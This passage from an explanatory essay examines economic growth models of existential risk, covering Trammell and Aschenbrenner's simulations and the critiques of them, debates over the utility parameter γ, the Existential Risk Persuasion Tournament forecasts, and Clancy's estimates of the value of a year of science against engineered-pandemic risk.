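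Trammell and Aschenbrenner say such figures omit output forgone through regulation and spending on measures that also guard against smaller disasters. If these cost the world 0.1 percent of its consumption, they would add about $72 billion a year to the total, more than 700 times Ord's figure. But most of that could be unrelated to AI, so the total could look adequate while spending on AI safety remained far too low.

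The target for comparison varies between versions of their own model. In the main simulation, even $100 million would be too much today, but the version in which the first safety measures are highly effective implies spending more than $700 billion a year worldwide.

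## How well the assumptions hold up

In the growth models, a rich society makes itself safe only if safety spending can control whatever causes the danger and people care less and less about further consumption. There is little data on either assumption, and critics dispute both.

### What causes the risk

According to Harris, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but doesn't accept it. His main objection is that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model has the hazard rise with consumption, while Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, depends on how easily people can make and spread biological materials, and a society could consume less without making that any harder.

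He also doubts that more safety work would be enough. To reduce the risk from asteroids much further, humanity would have to learn to deflect them. But mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, which could make a deadly impact more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their rebuilt model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The first objection no longer applies, because technology now raises the hazard directly, even if consumption stays the same. But they also assume that safety spending works against the whole hazard, so a society that gives up enough consumption can make any technology as safe as it likes. Thorstad's second objection is that this assumption may be false, and they address it only by assuming that β exceeds α.

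The result would change if safety measures had no effect on one small part of the danger. Suppose this part is 0.001 percent a year today, about a hundredth of today's hazard in the simulation, and grows by 2 percent a year along with technology. It would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe within about 360 years, however much the planner spent on safety. If technology grew by only 1 percent a year, this would take about 650 years, so slower growth would give people more time.

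The elasticities could also change. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.8 today because safety technology is primitive, but β will reach 2 within fifty years. An economist who measured both values perfectly today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable. Risk probably depends on which inventions come first and how well institutions keep working, and two constant exponents can't represent either.

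It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from technology that already exists. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Trammell guesses that existing things, such as nuclear stockpiles, cause most of today's hazard. To illustrate, he supposes that the hazard is 1 percent a century and that stopping growth would lower it only to 0.8 percent. A commenter, riceissa, started from Ord's estimates and thought that stopping growth would cut this century's risk from about 19 percent to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Much of the difference arises because Trammell's figure covers only the current hazard, while riceissa's includes dangers from technologies that don't exist yet.

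### Rivalry at any level of wealth

The same discussion quotes Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, who objects that the 2019 model treats safety as one collective choice by the whole world. He calls this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that chose collectively would spend nothing on nuclear war and have no nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that fear can persist however rich they become.

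Getting richer may not lead a country to give up dangerous weapons. Suppose that disarming would raise its yearly chance of being conquered by 1 percentage point, and that its leaders consider conquest half as bad as extinction. They will keep their weapons as long as these add less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of extinction. If the country gets richer, it has more to lose from both conquest and extinction, so this limit doesn't change. In the growth models, by contrast, people give up consumption for safety, and consumption matters less to them as they get richer.

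In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing increases rivals' consumption, they eventually stop racing once they are rich enough. This doesn't answer Shulman, who considers rivals that race for security.

A better reply is that rivalry explains only part of the shortfall in safety spending. For a given reduction in extinction risk, the US government might pay ten times as much if it cared about foreigners as much as Americans, and thousands of times as much if it gave full weight to future generations. But concern for the distant future can also make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preventive war, partly out of fear of lasting totalitarian rule.

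### Steering technologies separately

The rebuilt model has a single index of technology. An alternative assumption is that dangerous and protective technologies grow separately, and that the hazard is proportional to the ratio of dangerous to protective technology. The table starts from a hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Change | Growth of dangerous technology | Growth of protective technology | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
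|---|---|---|---|
| Protection grows faster | 2% | 2.5% | 82% |
| Both rates double | 4% | 5% | 90% |
| Half a point moves to protection | 1.5% | 3% | 94% |
| Danger grows faster | 2.5% | 2% | 0 |
| Both rates double | 5% | 4% | 0 |
| Half a point moves to protection | 2% | 2.5% | 82% |

Doubling the speed of everything helps only if protection is already growing faster than danger. Moving half a percentage point of growth from danger to protection helps both in the case where protection is growing faster and in the case where it is not. In the first case, it helps more than doubling the speed does.

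People may not be able to steer research this precisely. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann thought even military secrecy worked for perhaps five years at most. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near, since AI might provide the missing defences.

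Some research also shifts toward protection without a central planner directing it. Clancy cites evidence that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides its money among diseases roughly in line with the deaths they cause. The NIH's institute for infectious diseases grew quickly after AIDS appeared and again when the government began to fear bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 percent of new academic papers concerned Covid-19. An engineered pandemic that humanity survived would probably prompt a similar response.

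Society can also choose which goods to give up. If 10 percent of output caused 90 percent of the hazard, banning that output would remove 90 percent of the hazard, whereas giving up 10 percent of output in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation removes 19 percent. The enormous sacrifices in the simulation's later centuries could therefore be unnecessary.

### The evidence on γ

Long-run survival in the rebuilt model requires γ to be above 1, and the evidence for this is weaker than the usual value of 1.5 suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Hall (1988), Lucas (1994) and Chetty (2006), among others. Chetty uses the response of working hours to wages to set an upper limit on γ, so his result can't show that γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also call estimates of 2 or less standard, but that range includes values both above and below 1. Clancy follows his employer, the funder Open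 Philanthropy, in using logarithmic utility, which sets γ to exactly 1.

The value of life provides a more direct test. With the standard utility function, a 1 percent rise in income raises the dollar value of a year of life by

γ + 1/v percent

When v is 6, γ exceeds 1 only if the value of life rises by more than 1.17 percent. The conflicting studies Jones cites therefore imply values of γ from below 0.83 to about 1.8.

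Survival depends on whether utility has a ceiling at incomes that nobody has ever had, so better data wouldn't settle the question. People's choices today can't rule out that γ is 1.5 up to ten times today's consumption and 0.9 beyond that. In that case, the hazard in the simulation would eventually settle at 0.1 percent a year, about where it is now, and catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

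Future consumption will also include things that don't exist yet. Someone who could buy only more of today's goods might soon run out of uses for the money, but a treatment for ageing could make life much better. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological development could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. If he is right, a tenfold rise in measured consumption could correspond to very different standards of living, and a γ estimated from past incomes may be of little use for evaluating any of them.

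### How large the risk is now

The simulations set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the Stern Review. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad.

Forecasters disagree even more. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 170 people debated long-run dangers and revised their forecasts after seeing one another's arguments. About half were superforecasters, generalists with good records on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on particular risks. They also predicted what other participants would say. The table gives forecasts from the fifth of each group that did this best and the fifth that did it worst, along with two older estimates. The last column converts each figure into a constant yearly hazard.

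| Source | Chance of extinction or existential catastrophe | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford risk conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 over a century | 0.18% |
| Experts, worst at predicting others | 32% by 2100 | 0.5% |
| Experts, best at predicting others | 1.1% by 2100 | 0.014% |
| Superforecasters, worst at predicting others | 7% by 2100 | 0.09% |
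| Superforecasters, best at predicting others | 0.4% by 2100 | 0.005% |

The highest estimate of the danger from technology is about a hundred times the lowest. That range would matter enormously for long-run survival if safety spending didn't respond to the danger, but it matters less if policy follows the planner's rule. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 80 percent if technology were a tenth as dangerous as assumed, and a little under 50 percent if it were ten times as dangerous.

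When the hazard rate is uncertain, the lower estimates have the most effect on the chance of surviving into the distant future. If Stern's 0.1 percent a year and a rate of 0.01 percent are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, the same as with a constant hazard of 0.017 percent a year.

The tournament also provides some evidence on the shape of the curve. Clancy uses its forecasts to estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, assuming that AI or another catastrophe hasn't already transformed the world. For the experts, this chance rises from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13 percent. For the superforecasters, it goes from 0.04 to 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Both sequences look like a Kuznets curve, but only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy warns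 that most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

### What a year of science is worth

Clancy mainly asks whether society should speed up science if doing so brings engineered pandemics closer. He leaves out risks from AI itself because AI progress comes mainly from companies outside the academic system. His model compares the world as it is with one that stops all science for a year. With the pause, small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses a year later, but people also lose a year's worth of discoveries.

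A simplified version has a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild, each with lifetime welfare U. An extra year of science exposes both to an additional risk d of dying in a man-made pandemic, at a cost of 2dU. It also raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 percent through higher income and by 0.261 percent through better health. The two sides are equal when

d = (0.125% + 0.261%)/2 ≈ 0.19%

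In the full model, the danger begins after 15 years. The benefits take 74 years to arrive, because science takes 20 years to become technology and the technology takes another 54 to spread around the world. In a one-year pause, the world loses a quarter of one year's technological growth and a little over half of one year's health improvement. Clancy also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that something like transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. After that, the model includes no further benefits or harms from the extra year of science.

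The next table gives the return on a dollar of science as a multiple of the benefit from giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the simpler model, better health makes the population grow faster forever. The more realistic model keeps the number of births constant and lets health improvements slow down.

| Extra yearly risk of death from engineered pandemics | Simpler model | More realistic model |
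|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 | 48 |
| Level at which the return is zero | 0.15% | 0.13% |

Clancy prefers the second model and puts the return at roughly 60 to 70. The break-even risk is equivalent to a pandemic that kills half of humanity about every 350 years. That risk is more than three times the experts' forecast and over 60 times the superforecasters'. Assuming that the danger starts immediately hardly changes the results.

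### When extinction changes the answer

These returns leave out the loss of the long-run future. In the more realistic model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present welfare on the superforecasters' mortality forecast, and about 8 days on the experts'. But it also adds a year of exposure to a possible extinction, with a chance of 1 in 625,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 4,400 on the experts'. Dividing the benefit by the risk gives the value of the future at which science stops being worthwhile:

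Superforecasters: about 19,000 years of present world welfare

Experts: about 95 years

If incomes keep growing by 1 percent a year and population stays constant, the future is worth 95 years to someone who discounts it at 1.4 percent a year and 19,000 years to someone who discounts it at 0.05 percent. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, who discounts at 2 percent, would therefore accept the extra year of science on either forecast, but someone who discounts at 1 percent would reject it on the experts' forecast.

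Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, for three reasons. The first is that participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk, as the earlier table shows. They may have understood the arguments better, but predicting others' answers doesn't test whether their own estimates of risk were right.

He also suspects that the experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for the least worried third. AI has little to do with asteroids or volcanoes, so a general tendency to expect disaster is a plausible explanation for the difference.

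His remaining evidence is weaker. In an earlier study, biosecurity experts and futurists forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. Their lowest estimates add up to 1.2 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their highest to 5.4. Apparently only one attack happened. If 2.75 was the correct expectation, there was about a one in four chance of seeing one attack or none, so the record is clear evidence against only the highest estimates.

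Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75 percent chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that science has already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would achieve nothing. If it hasn't, he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

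Clancy declines to draw a final answer from these probabilities because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. By a rough calculation, the expected loss from the case with a 6 percent probability exceeds the ordinary benefits of science if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But the case in which faster science brings safety sooner is equally likely and could cancel that loss. Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, which avoids the calculation but assumes that policy can reduce the risk without slowing science.

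The results also depend on how soon AI might transform the world. Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that present trends end. This includes 1.6 percent for transformative AI, or about a 27 percent chance by 2043. If the total were 5 percent, present trends would have an even chance of ending within 14 years. The chance that they last until the benefits arrive would then fall from 22 to 2 percent, while the chance that they last until the danger begins would fall only from 74 to 46 percent. In the simpler model, the return without any pandemic danger would drop from 331 to about 4, and the break-even risk from 0.15 to about 0.014 percent. The experts' forecast is well above that level, so on their figures an extra year of science would do more harm than good, even without counting extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, it would still be worthwhile.
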